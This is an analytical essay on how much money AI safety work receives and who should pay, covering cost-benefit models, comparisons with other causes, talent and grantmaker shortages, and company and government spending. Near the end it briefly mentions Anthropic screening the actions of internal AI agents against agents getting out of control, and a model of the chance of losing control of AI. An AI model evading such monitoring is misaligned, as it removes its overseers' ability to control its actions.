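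If spending a year's GDP would eliminate only a quarter of the removable risk, the second term rises to 0.4, the result is negative, and the best amount to spend is zero. Halving the risk again would also bring the answer to about zero. But Jones has a survey to support his figure for the risk and official guidance for the value of a life, while he has no data on the effectiveness of spending. His simulations let ξ take any value from zero to 99%.

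The model's high percentages also conflict with the $10 million value of life on which they depend. In the baseline case, people spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $134,000 each in total. In return, their risk of death falls from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. This appears to be because the March 2025 version of the model compares the benefit with only one year's spending, although the spending lasts ten years.

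If we count the cost of all ten years and keep the other baseline assumptions, no spending is worthwhile at a risk of 1%. Spending becomes worthwhile above a risk of about 2.4%, and at 5% the best amount to spend is about 8% of GDP a year. The averages from the simulations are probably too high for the same reason. Jones's main conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified, could still be right, but only if the risk is well above his baseline or safety work achieves more per dollar than he assumes.

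Jones's comparison with Covid-19 gives some support to the 1% figure without using the model. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. At that ratio, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for ten years. Jones accepts that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. The two cases also differ because people could watch infections fall when they stayed at home, while AI safety researchers have no similar way to see whether the risk of a catastrophe is falling.

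### What other dangers receive

Coefficient Giving supports its case by comparing AI safety with climate change. Donors gave roughly $9 billion to $15 billion to climate work in 2023, which Coefficient Giving put at about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. The main funders awarded only about $548 million in 2025, after a year of fast growth, so Coefficient Giving was probably using a broader count. A narrower one would have made the gap wider.

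The comparison has since changed. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that donors gave $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion to climate mitigation in 2024, the latest year with a known total. That is about 7 to 12 times the $1.57 billion that AI safety funders are expected to award in 2026.

AI safety looks well funded compared with nuclear security. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put private giving for nuclear security at about $47 million a year, using data from 2014 to 2020. About $15 million of that came from the MacArthur Foundation, which has since left the field. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for one new alignment organisation, Resolution, more than three times Toma's annual figure for all private nuclear security giving.

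The donors who remain in the nuclear field turn away many proposals. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced a joint fund of up to $10.2 million. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the joint fund's first round drew nearly 500 applications, including promising proposals requesting more than $68 million in total, and awarded $5.4 million.

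Biosecurity, the work of preventing or containing disease outbreaks, is harder to measure. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* estimates that donors give about $1 billion a year, mostly from large health funders such as the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation. Only about 4%, or $40 million, goes to work aimed at the worst biological catastrophes. The estimate took no more than 40 hours, and its author was about 70% confident the figures were right to within a factor of two or three. The $40 million figure is also out of date, since Coefficient Giving alone committed $65 million to biosecurity in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

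| Field | Yearly giving | Period and source |
|---|---|---|
| Climate mitigation | $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion | 2024, ClimateWorks |
| Biosecurity, all | about $1 billion | about 2023, *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* |
| AI safety | $548 million | 2025, main funders' awards |
| Nuclear security | $47 million | average for 2014 to 2020, Toma |
| Biosecurity, worst catastrophes only | about $40 million | about 2023, *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* |

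These comparisons don't show that AI safety has enough money, because nuclear security may have far too little, as Toma argues. She compares its private funding with the $63.4 billion a year that the US government spends in the nuclear field, much of it on weapons. The ratio is about 1,350 to 1, worse than the 750 to 1 between the four big technology firms' capex and AI safety giving in 2025. But the figures weaken the claim that donors have neglected AI in particular. A donor who wanted to support the most neglected work on catastrophes could reasonably have chosen nuclear security.

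Donors in the nuclear field have also pulled back when they doubted that their money was having an effect. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) reports that the number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994. Some funders thought that arms control had stalled, and after the Cold War ended, many analysts doubted that private money had done much to end it. In 2021 MacArthur announced that it would leave the field after a final three-year programme of about $30 million, because its board had decided that its goals for 2025 were out of reach.

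### Who should pay, and whether paying would help

Some readers have used Jones's result to measure how far donors have fallen short. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) uses it to claim that the field needs over a thousand times more money (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). Even 1% of American GDP is about 570 times what the main funders awarded in 2025.

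But Jones's figure is a total for society, and donors could not supply it. ClimateWorks estimates that climate mitigation receives about 2.1% of all philanthropic giving, which implies that donors worldwide give roughly $560 billion to $880 billion a year to all causes. Spending $310 billion on AI safety would take about 35% to 55% of that. The 4% of GDP that Covid-19 cost was income that the whole country went without, not money that donors paid. The closest equivalent for AI would be growth lost by developing it more slowly.

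Shulman and Thornley use the same kind of cost-benefit reasoning as Jones and conclude that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. If governments and companies should provide most of the money, a shortfall of hundreds of billions of dollars doesn't mean donors have failed.

People who want donors to give more can argue that someone has to act while governments do not. Founders Pledge's *Global catastrophic biological risks* quotes a former senior American official as saying that "without philanthropists funding work in this area, it's not going to get funded". Founders Pledge advises donors, so it has an interest in making this point. The official was talking about biosecurity, but the reasoning also applies to AI safety, because when other funders hold back, the best projects go without money and the next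 donor's dollar can do more.

That reply still depends on the money lowering the risk. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) notes that work such as Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. If it would not, much of the benefit of safety research disappears. If it would, but no affordable research could prevent the harm, the best amount to spend on research is zero. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the main unknown is how productive safety research is. Safety research in that model also uses the same computing power that makes AI more capable, so doing more of it leaves less for improving AI.

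The test is much easier to pass for the sums that donors control. If each of roughly 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, an extra billion dollars is worth spending if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by more than about one in 3.4 million. On Jones's baseline assumptions, the first billion would lower it by only about one in nine million, which is not quite enough. But he set those assumptions by imagining the effect of spending a whole year's GDP, so they are a poor guide to the first few projects in a young field. Those projects would be worth funding if they were three times as productive as his curve implies, and the required productivity would be lower if the lives of people outside the United States count too.

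## The view that people and good projects are scarcer than money

Even if AI safety deserves far more money than donors now give, they still have to find people who can spend it well. The ratio of giving to industry spending doesn't show whether they can, because it would be the same whether a hundred excellent projects were waiting for money or none. People who reject the ratio argue that the field has lacked researchers, managers, founders and grantmakers more than money. The careers charity 80,000 Hours says this is because donors can raise money quickly, but training researchers takes time, and people who can lead or mentor others are probably scarcer still. McAleese repeats this explanation in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*.

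Someone can hold this view and still want donors to give more. Coefficient Giving, for example, calls the field underfunded but also writes that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them".

### How returns fall

A field can reach the limit of its absorptive capacity, the point beyond which results per dollar fall sharply. For example, a hypothetical research group has two senior researchers, who can each properly supervise four juniors. Each junior costs $250,000 a year and, with proper supervision, writes one useful paper a year. If the group hires more than eight juniors, the extra ones produce less.

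| Yearly spending on juniors | Juniors | Useful papers | Average cost per paper | Cost of each extra paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 8 | 8 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| $3 million | 12 | 10 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| $4 million | 16 | 11 | $364,000 | $1,000,000 |

At $4 million, the average number of papers per million dollars still looks respectable, but the fourth million bought only one paper. The group's absorptive capacity is about $2 million. A third senior researcher would raise it to $3 million, and the third million would then buy four papers instead of two.

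Spending beyond that point can still be worthwhile. If the danger is great enough, a useful paper may be worth a million dollars, and donors should keep giving after they run out of cheaper papers to fund. Falling returns are a reason to look for more senior researchers, but they justify stopping only if the next result is worth less than it costs.

Real organisations describe a similar limit. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Interviewees said that even with money available, a senior researcher could mentor only so many juniors before quality fell. Organisations therefore hired people who needed little supervision, and relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. The report is a summary of impressions, and MATS has an interest in the subject because it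 trains researchers and asks for donations. But the report also includes evidence that talent was not the only limit, since some larger organisations clearly had room to grow but were stopped by their own headcount rules.

### What acceptance rates can tell

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what the field has published about hiring, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, though it still projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete such programmes in 2026. These low acceptance rates can be consistent with a shortage of good people. Many of the programmes also leave places empty, which suggests that they get too few applicants their selectors consider good enough. Selectors may be wrong about some of those they reject, because a programme with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each.

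McAleese thought the summer 2023 MATS programme pointed to a shortage of leaders who could mentor participants or set up similar programmes. Neither applicants nor money seemed to be lacking, since the programme accepted about 60 of 460 applicants and cost less than $1 million.

Acceptance rates from grant rounds are just as hard to interpret. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) accepted about 19% of proposals in one round in 2021 and 54% in another. The FTX fund, which had far more money, accepted about 4%. These rates depend on the number and quality of applications as well as the budget, so a rich fund that attracts many weak applications can accept a smaller share than a poor fund that attracts few applications. The figures would be much more informative if funders also reported how many rejected applications they would have funded with a bigger budget.

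Money can also become scarcer than people even if the supply of people doesn't change. According to *Alignment grantmaking is funding-limited right now*, grantmakers had said for several years that they could fund every project they found promising and have money left over, but this reversed within a month or two. Lightspeed Grants, a programme financed mainly by Tallinn that aimed to give away $5 million in its first round, reportedly received far more applications than it could fund. This evidence was mostly word of mouth, but it suggests that neither shortage is necessarily permanent. Giving is set to nearly triple in 2026, so the case that people are scarcer than money is stronger now than it was then.

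McAleese also points out that whether talent is scarcer than money depends on how skilled someone must be to count as talent. A funder that accepts only the best 5% of applicants will run out of people first, while one that accepts half will run out of money first. Much of the dispute is therefore about how quickly results worsen as funders accept weaker applicants, which acceptance rates don't measure.

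### Too few people to choose the grants

Philanthropy also needs people to choose the grants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, that 30 to 60 people in the world choose grants for AI safety. The main funders awarded $548 million in 2025, or $9 million to $18 million per grantmaker. The $1,568 million expected for 2026 would be $26 million to $52 million each if the number of grantmakers stayed the same. But that number has been growing. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled over the same period.

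Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026) that a new grantmaker at the organization would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he said, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. This shortage of people undermines the idea that good projects are scarce. If money is idle because nobody has time to examine proposals, there must be some worth examining, or projects a grantmaker could help start.

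Scott Alexander, a blogger who has served as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), found the claim puzzling. In a comment on the post he named five organisations, including METR and the Tarbell Center, that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use. If SFF's part-time recommenders could find such places for money in a month or two, he asked, why couldn't Coefficient Giving? Muehlhauser replied that an organisation he rates highly can still be short of money for several reasons:

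- It wants other funders, and their money is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's.
- It could do some good with more money, but too little per dollar to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.
- It found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and nobody has had time to look again.
- It is waiting in the queue for a review.

The first reason is a reason for other donors to give. The second is falling returns, which more grantmakers wouldn't fix. The last two support Muehlhauser's case for hiring. He gave no figures for how common each reason is, so his reply explains how either man could be right but doesn't establish which one is.

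Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, doubted that the field was short of grantmakers. He estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and about 50 made grants, or 28 workers for each grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten staff, that is fewer than three organisations per grantmaker, and many of the grants are renewals. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio left out the most time-consuming work, which is finding founders and helping them set up new organisations. That answer is fair only if such efforts succeed, and Aaron Scher wrote in July that he had seen no evidence that would justify confidence in them.

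Coefficient Giving's own recruitment is evidence of how high it sets the bar. It extended the deadline for these jobs because of "insufficient applications", yet a rejection email that a commenter quoted put the final total at more than 1,500. Muehlhauser had already explained that rounds often end with too few people above the bar, and that Coefficient Giving doesn't hire below it, partly because managers' time is scarce too. It has hired people straight from university, so lack of experience isn't always the obstacle. But if an unfilled post really leaves $30 million idle for a year, a slightly weaker grantmaker would have to make very poor choices to be worse than nobody. Coefficient Giving has since moved some way in this direction by shortening its investigations and requiring, for a typical grant, the active approval of only one person besides the main investigator.

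The shortage probably hurts small applicants most. LTFF's median AI safety grant was about $25,000, a tenth of Open Philanthropy's, and it has made 100 to 200 grants a year with part-time staff equivalent to roughly one full-time person. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that the fund was already short of capacity in 2023, partly because its managers left quickly. In April 2026 it was looking for new leaders, and applicants could face delays. Larger funders don't easily fill the gap. *We’re building grantmaking.ai* points out that many small projects fall below those funders' thresholds, and that outsiders can't tell whether a project is fully funded or will close without another $30,000.

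### Pay and the price of talent

An employer who can't find good staff at one salary may find them at a higher one, so some of the shortage of people could be a shortage of money. The available pay figures are old. McAleese estimated 2023 median salaries at $200,000 for Google DeepMind, $290,000 for OpenAI and $360,000 for Anthropic. He also suggested that an employee costs an organisation about twice their salary, including benefits, offices, computing and so on. By that rule, employing 1,000 people at Anthropic's 2023 median would cost about $720 million a year, well above what the main funders awarded in 2025.

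Even that sum excludes company shares, which can be worth far more than salaries when a company's value rises quickly. Charities have no shares to offer, so independent organisations must rely partly on people who care about the work or want the freedom to criticise the companies. Higher salaries would give these organisations more candidates to choose from but wouldn't close the pay gap.

Pay isn't the only barrier to joining the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people, with an average of 15 years' professional experience, who called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. *There should be more AI safety orgs* argues that plenty of talent is going unused because existing organisations grow too slowly to absorb it. Its author had recently founded an AI safety organisation and admits to being biased. If this argument is correct, the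 field is short of founders, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found only anecdotal evidence of such a shortage, mostly from a handful of organisations.

### Resolution

The largest test of these arguments so far is Resolution, a non-profit that aims to find stronger reasons for trusting an advanced AI system before anyone builds it. In *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026) reported its launch in June under its original name, Sequent. Its founders came from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, and from the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads it.

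In its launch post, Resolution said it wanted to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. In July it announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as Pirate Wires (2026) reported. The commitment is twice the total McAleese found for all the main funders in 2023. According to Resolution, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation.

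The money will mainly pay for researchers, computing power and regrants. Resolution wants to hire leading researchers in several branches of alignment theory, at salaries well above those of universities and most non-profits, and have them work closely together. The computing power is for small and medium-sized experiments and for AI models that help with proofs and code. A small part of the base grant is for regranting to researchers elsewhere and to services that the field shares.

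A rough calculation shows how a fairly small organisation could use so much money. If Resolution grew steadily from almost nobody to 80 people over two years, and each cost $600,000 a year (McAleese's estimate for an OpenAI or Anthropic employee in 2023), staff would cost about $48 million in total. That would leave $60 million of the base grant, plus any conditional money, for computing, regrants and later years. Resolution says it will prepare to raise at least ten times its first target if automated research goes well, so computing could come to cost much more than salaries.

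People who think money is the main shortage can point to how quickly this happened. A group of researchers had a plan that small non-profits could not carry out, and it was funded within weeks of a donor offering a very large sum. AI companies may also demand strict security before they give outsiders access to their best models. That is hard to pay for with a $25,000 grant, and Resolution itself argues that a single large organisation can share the cost.

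The case also supports the opposite view. The founders already worked on alignment, so at first the grant moved experienced people within the field and added few, if any, new ones. Their old team had run the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme, and that work must now be done by others or go undone. The $52 million condition also shows that Coefficient Giving did not assume hiring would succeed.

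Resolution names the shortage of experienced people for founding teams as one obstacle to spending money in the field, and says it may make the shortage worse by recruiting the same people as other organizations. It doesn't currently plan to take on researchers who need a lot of mentoring, and accepts that this could reduce their opportunities.

So the size of the grant does little to show whether money or talent is scarcer. If, by 2028, many of Resolution's staff had come from outside AI safety and the teams that lost people had replaced them, that would be good evidence that money was scarcer. If Resolution had mostly hired from other safety groups and had struggled to claim the $52 million, the case for talent being scarcer would be stronger. Its research could still fail in the first case, or succeed in the second because concentrating good people in one place may help even if their total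 number stays the same.

### Whether money can create talent

The main reply to the talent view, according to McAleese, is that money can also train people. A lack of researchers may come from a lack of training places, which may come from a lack of funds. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* says that the commitments FAR.AI received in 2025 would help it grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and support at least 20 fellows annually. Not all of this money is strictly philanthropic, since one of the funders is a safety fund supported by the AI companies' own industry body.

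The reply works less well for the scarcest people. A fellowship can turn a capable graduate into a junior researcher in months, but it takes up mentors' time. In the invented research group above, training more juniors would only lengthen the queue for the two seniors. Some juniors will eventually become seniors, so training is worthwhile over five or ten years, but it offers little to someone who expects dangerous AI within three.

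Coefficient Giving is trying to find experienced people directly. In September 2026 it launched a call for founders, and its *Project Tailwind* describes top talent as "the bottleneck to progress". The project uses talent scouts, holds pitch days and pays a bounty to people who refer successful founders. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists funding of $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million to expand one. Founders can pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries. Coefficient Giving does not expect to answer every submission and may stop taking them if too many arrive, which suggests that people who can assess founders may also be scarce.

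Existing organisations may be easier to expand. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Epoch, which tracks progress in AI, is roughly tripling its capacity, and its award is more than double what Coefficient Giving had given it over the previous four years. These sums suggest that organisations with good managers can quickly increase how much money they can use. But the sums are planned spending, and it is too early to know whether results will grow as fast as budgets.

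Computing power could raise the limit further, because an experienced researcher who directs AI systems might run many more experiments without supervising more people. A small staff could then spend a large budget usefully. But the people MATS interviewed found that senior engineers got much more from AI tools than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code. Resolution likewise says that current models lack the best researchers' judgement about which theorems and experiments are worth pursuing, and that automation can't be relied on to work in time. Automation would then let each experienced person use more money, but it would also make experienced people even more valuable.

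### The evidence that would settle it

The most useful evidence would come from applications that funders rejected. Funders could record the sum requested, the reviewers' score and the main reason for each refusal, which might be a weak plan, a lack of money or a lack of time to investigate. They could then publish totals without naming anyone. If many well-scored proposals were refused for lack of money, that would support the case for more donations. If they were refused for lack of time to investigate, funders would need more grantmakers or quicker decisions.

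Scores are only predictions, so someone would also need to track how the projects turn out. SFF lists projects it would fund if it had more than Tallinn's money, and some of these will have found other donors. After two years, independent researchers could compare the results per dollar of projects just inside his budget with those of projects just outside it, ideally without knowing which were which. Similar results would mean that returns were falling slowly and that the field could have used more money. Much worse results from the projects outside the budget would support the view that good projects had run out. The closest existing check, Open Philanthropy's look at the eight extra projects of 2015, covers far too few projects to settle the question for the field in 2026.

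Recruitment could provide a quicker test. If organisations offered higher salaries for some senior posts and counted how many more strong candidates applied from outside the field, they would learn how far higher pay can reduce the shortage. They should separately count people who move from other safety groups, because each move leaves a vacancy in the old group.

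## The view that companies and governments should pay

AI companies already have experienced researchers, computing power and access to the newest models, which independent safety groups struggle to get. Some people conclude that companies should pay for most safety work and governments for much of the rest. If they are right, companies and governments are mainly responsible for any shortfall in safety spending, and comparing donors' giving with the industry's budget wrongly puts the blame on donors.

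One argument for this view is that a company that keeps the profits from AI but bears only a small part of the losses will take more risk than society would choose. Anthropic could seek a valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion runs a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Its shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss as investors is $2 billion. At $10 million a life, the expected loss to Americans alone is $3.4 trillion. No company could pay the damages, so lawsuits can't correct this afterwards, and the payment has to come before the harm.

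Another argument for this view is that safety knowledge is a public good: once it is published, everyone can use it. Suppose a test for dangerous behaviour costs $100 million to develop and would save each of five companies $40 million. Together they would save $200 million, but none would pay for the test alone, and each would prefer that the others paid. A levy of $20 million on each company would cover the cost and leave each $20 million better off. A donor could pay instead, but the companies could easily afford to share the cost.

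Governments have accepted, at least in words, that developers of the most advanced AI are responsible for the safety of their systems. *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that they recognised this at the UK's AI summit in 2023.

### One-third of research budgets

The best-known proposal for how much to pay comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. They asked "major tech companies and public funders" to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on a list of research problems and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". The proposal covers public funders as well as companies and applies only to research and development, though people sometimes quote it as a demand on companies alone or as a share of all their AI spending. It uses the broad sense of safety, since the listed problems include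 bias as well as loss of control. The paper gives no calculation to support one-third.

The sums would still far exceed what donors give. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. If half of that goes to research and development, as it did in 2025 by one estimate, a third of that half would be about $8.3 billion. That is more than five times what all the main funders expect to award in 2026, and it covers only one company's computing, not its salaries.

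Later proposals differ in who would choose the research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that developers reserve a minimum share of their computing power for safety research that outsiders can see. This would leave the work inside the companies. A levy, such as the chip tax Jones suggests, would let a public body choose the projects. A 1% levy on the four largest firms' planned capital spending for 2026 would raise about $7.5 billion, though it would also tax data centres that have little to do with dangerous models.

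Bengio and colleagues also want developers to make safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system keeps risks within acceptable limits. Developers would bear the cost, but would not have to spend a fixed percentage of their budgets. Making a safety case would cost little for a weak model and might be impossible for a very powerful one. In principle this is better than a spending rule, which a company could meet by spending a third of its budget on poor research. But a spending rule is easier to check, and regulators may not yet know enough to judge a safety case.

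### What a spending rule might cost

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) can be used to estimate the effect of such a rule. In Gan's model, a developer starts by giving 50% of its computing power to making AI more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to get from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top experts, with a 75% chance of losing control on the way. Gan takes both figures from an example by the AI Futures Project and does not present them as forecasts.

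Half of the safety learning in the model needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, s:

learning rate = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5%)

Suppose the developer had to use a third of its research computing for safety, without changing how much computing serves customers. Research uses 55% of the total, so safety's share would rise from 5% to about 18%, and capability research would fall from 50% to about 37%. The formula then gives a learning rate of about 1.46, so nearly four times as much safety computing produces only 46% more learning. With the same shares, Gan's other equations give an end to the period about 1.8 months later and a chance of catastrophe of about 47%, down from 75%.

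The short delay is the more useful result, because it suggests that a one-third rule need not slow AI development much. The delay is short partly because the model assumes that progress also rises only with the square root of computing power. The fall in risk depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured, as with Jones's model. Gan set this productivity by assuming that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%.

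The computing power could also come from customers. Whether that would be better depends partly on whether customers could use the computing power that research no longer needs once the dangerous period ends. If they could use all of it, delaying that moment would deprive them of a lot, and taking some of their share during the period would do less harm. If they couldn't use it, slowing research would do less harm. The answer also depends on the share that research already takes. At the budget Gan mainly uses, once capability research's share exceeds 64%, the computing power should come from that research, however much customers could use afterward. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's computing costs were for something other than paying customers, which points to cutting capability research. But that 73% also includes free users and some safety work, so the true research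 share could be below 64%.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI is the only large company that has publicly promised a specific share of its computing power to AI safety. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and said it would give the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its remaining members.

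*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team, who said the team never received close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more capacity in between, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. The sources spoke anonymously and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". A much later investigation by The New Yorker put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which only briefly summarizes the investigation.

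The promise was vague as well as unfulfilled. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, so 20% of the 2023 amount would have been about 2% of capacity two years later. A rule meant to last would have to use a share of current computing power.

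The losses went beyond one team. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. Some continued similar work elsewhere, as Leike did at Anthropic, so the industry lost less safety work than OpenAI did.

### What companies spend now

The best current figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research between 13 and 20 July 2026. Three news reports agree on that figure but differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. Reuters' Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* report that it was safety's share of research carried out by AI itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that it was the share of all research computing that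 went to AI-driven work, which would not be a measure of safety work.

Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, it came to about $360 million, nearly half of the $784 million that all the main funders expected to award in the same period. A one-third share for safety would have been almost $2 billion.

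The $360 million figure is a rough estimate, because it applies one week's share to half a year and treats all internal use as research. It also leaves out salaries, which could add a lot. Even so, it supports the case for company funding. A single developer can pay for safety research on a scale that only the largest donors can match, and if Anthropic's estimate is typical of its year, the company devotes less than a fifth of the proposed share to safety research.

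The Indian Express reports that Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus Reuters reviewed, but warned investors that this research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, but that total does not show how many work on safety.

Companies also fund some outside work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million in initial commitments, some of it from philanthropists, including Tallinn. Anthropic's prospectus includes a $200 million commitment to work with governments on studying AI's effects on economies and society, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Studying those effects counts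 as safety work only in the broad sense.

### Why safety work is hard to separate

Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less likely to do something harmful and easier to sell. Anthropic counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work, so its 6% safety share is a conservative figure. If, for example, another 20% of its research computing served both purposes equally, the safety share could range from 6% to 26%, depending on how that work was counted. Gan adds that the estimate relies on best-effort labels.

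Spending on monitoring is also hard to classify. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic screens each action before an agent takes it, and blocked about one in 47,000. This screening protects against agents that get out of control, but a company with no interest in catastrophic risk would also want to stop its agents from deleting files or leaking secrets. An accountant could reasonably call it safety spending, security spending or an ordinary cost of running agents.

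Some safety costs, such as revenue lost to delays, never appear in a budget. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so losing even 5% of one month's revenue to a delay would have cost it about $280 million, not far below the estimate for half a year of safety computing. The company's willingness to accept such costs is disputed. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety. A prospectus is written for investors, who may not welcome such costs, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do.

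### What governments have paid

The UK has one of the largest public programmes. In 2023 its government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and does its own research. That is about $134 million (at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's later gift), less than Coefficient Giving approved for Resolution alone. ARIA, a UK agency that funds high-risk research, budgeted £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a multi-year programme that seeks mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within set limits.

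The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. It began with "over £15 million", according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). In February 2026 OpenAI added $7.5 million (£5.6 million), and the total passed £27 million. The fund gives researchers up to £1 million each. Its first round awarded the £27 million to about 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000.

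Only part of the £27 million is government money. The backers include Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a donor fund already counted in the totals for philanthropy. OpenAI's share is $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total. That is large compared with most grants in the field, but OpenAI would spend as much on computing in about 80 minutes at its planned rate of $50 billion a year.

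The UK AI Security Institute also has a smaller programme that studies what happens when AI spreads through hospitals, power grids and other systems. The institute gave about £4 million to 20 such projects, according to *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026). In 2023, the US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on the safety of machine-learning systems, with $5 million of it from Open Philanthropy. This shows that public funding can depend on private donors even when a government agency runs the competition.

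A few donors could match any of these programmes, which are small compared with the companies' research budgets. Governments could pay far more, but so far they have mainly contributed by building institutions that can test models and choose research.

### Whether donors would still be needed

People who favour philanthropy reply that companies choose research that helps their products. OpenAI's record partly supports this. After the Superalignment team ended, OpenAI's leaders said they would emphasise testing models under development much more than theoretical ways to make future ones safe. Testing helps with the next product release, while theory may take years and benefit competitors as much as OpenAI. OpenAI says that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe, and it gave its $7.5 million to support ideas that researchers can pursue outside the leading companies.

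This reply is a weaker argument against a levy than against a required spending share, because the public body that received the levy could fund the theory. A company with a spending quota would probably fill it first with work that also improved its products, especially if it could decide what counted as safety.

Governments can fund work with no commercial use, but they usually take longer. The Alignment Project took almost seven months from its launch to announce its first grants, while Resolution got its $160 million within six weeks of a first conversation. The slower process reached many more people, though. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and invited 101 of the applicants to submit full proposals. About 40 of those 101 got no funding. Funding them all at the average grant size would have cost around £18 million. If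 many were good, a donor could have relied on the government's screening and funded them quickly. Speed matters less if dangerous AI is decades away.

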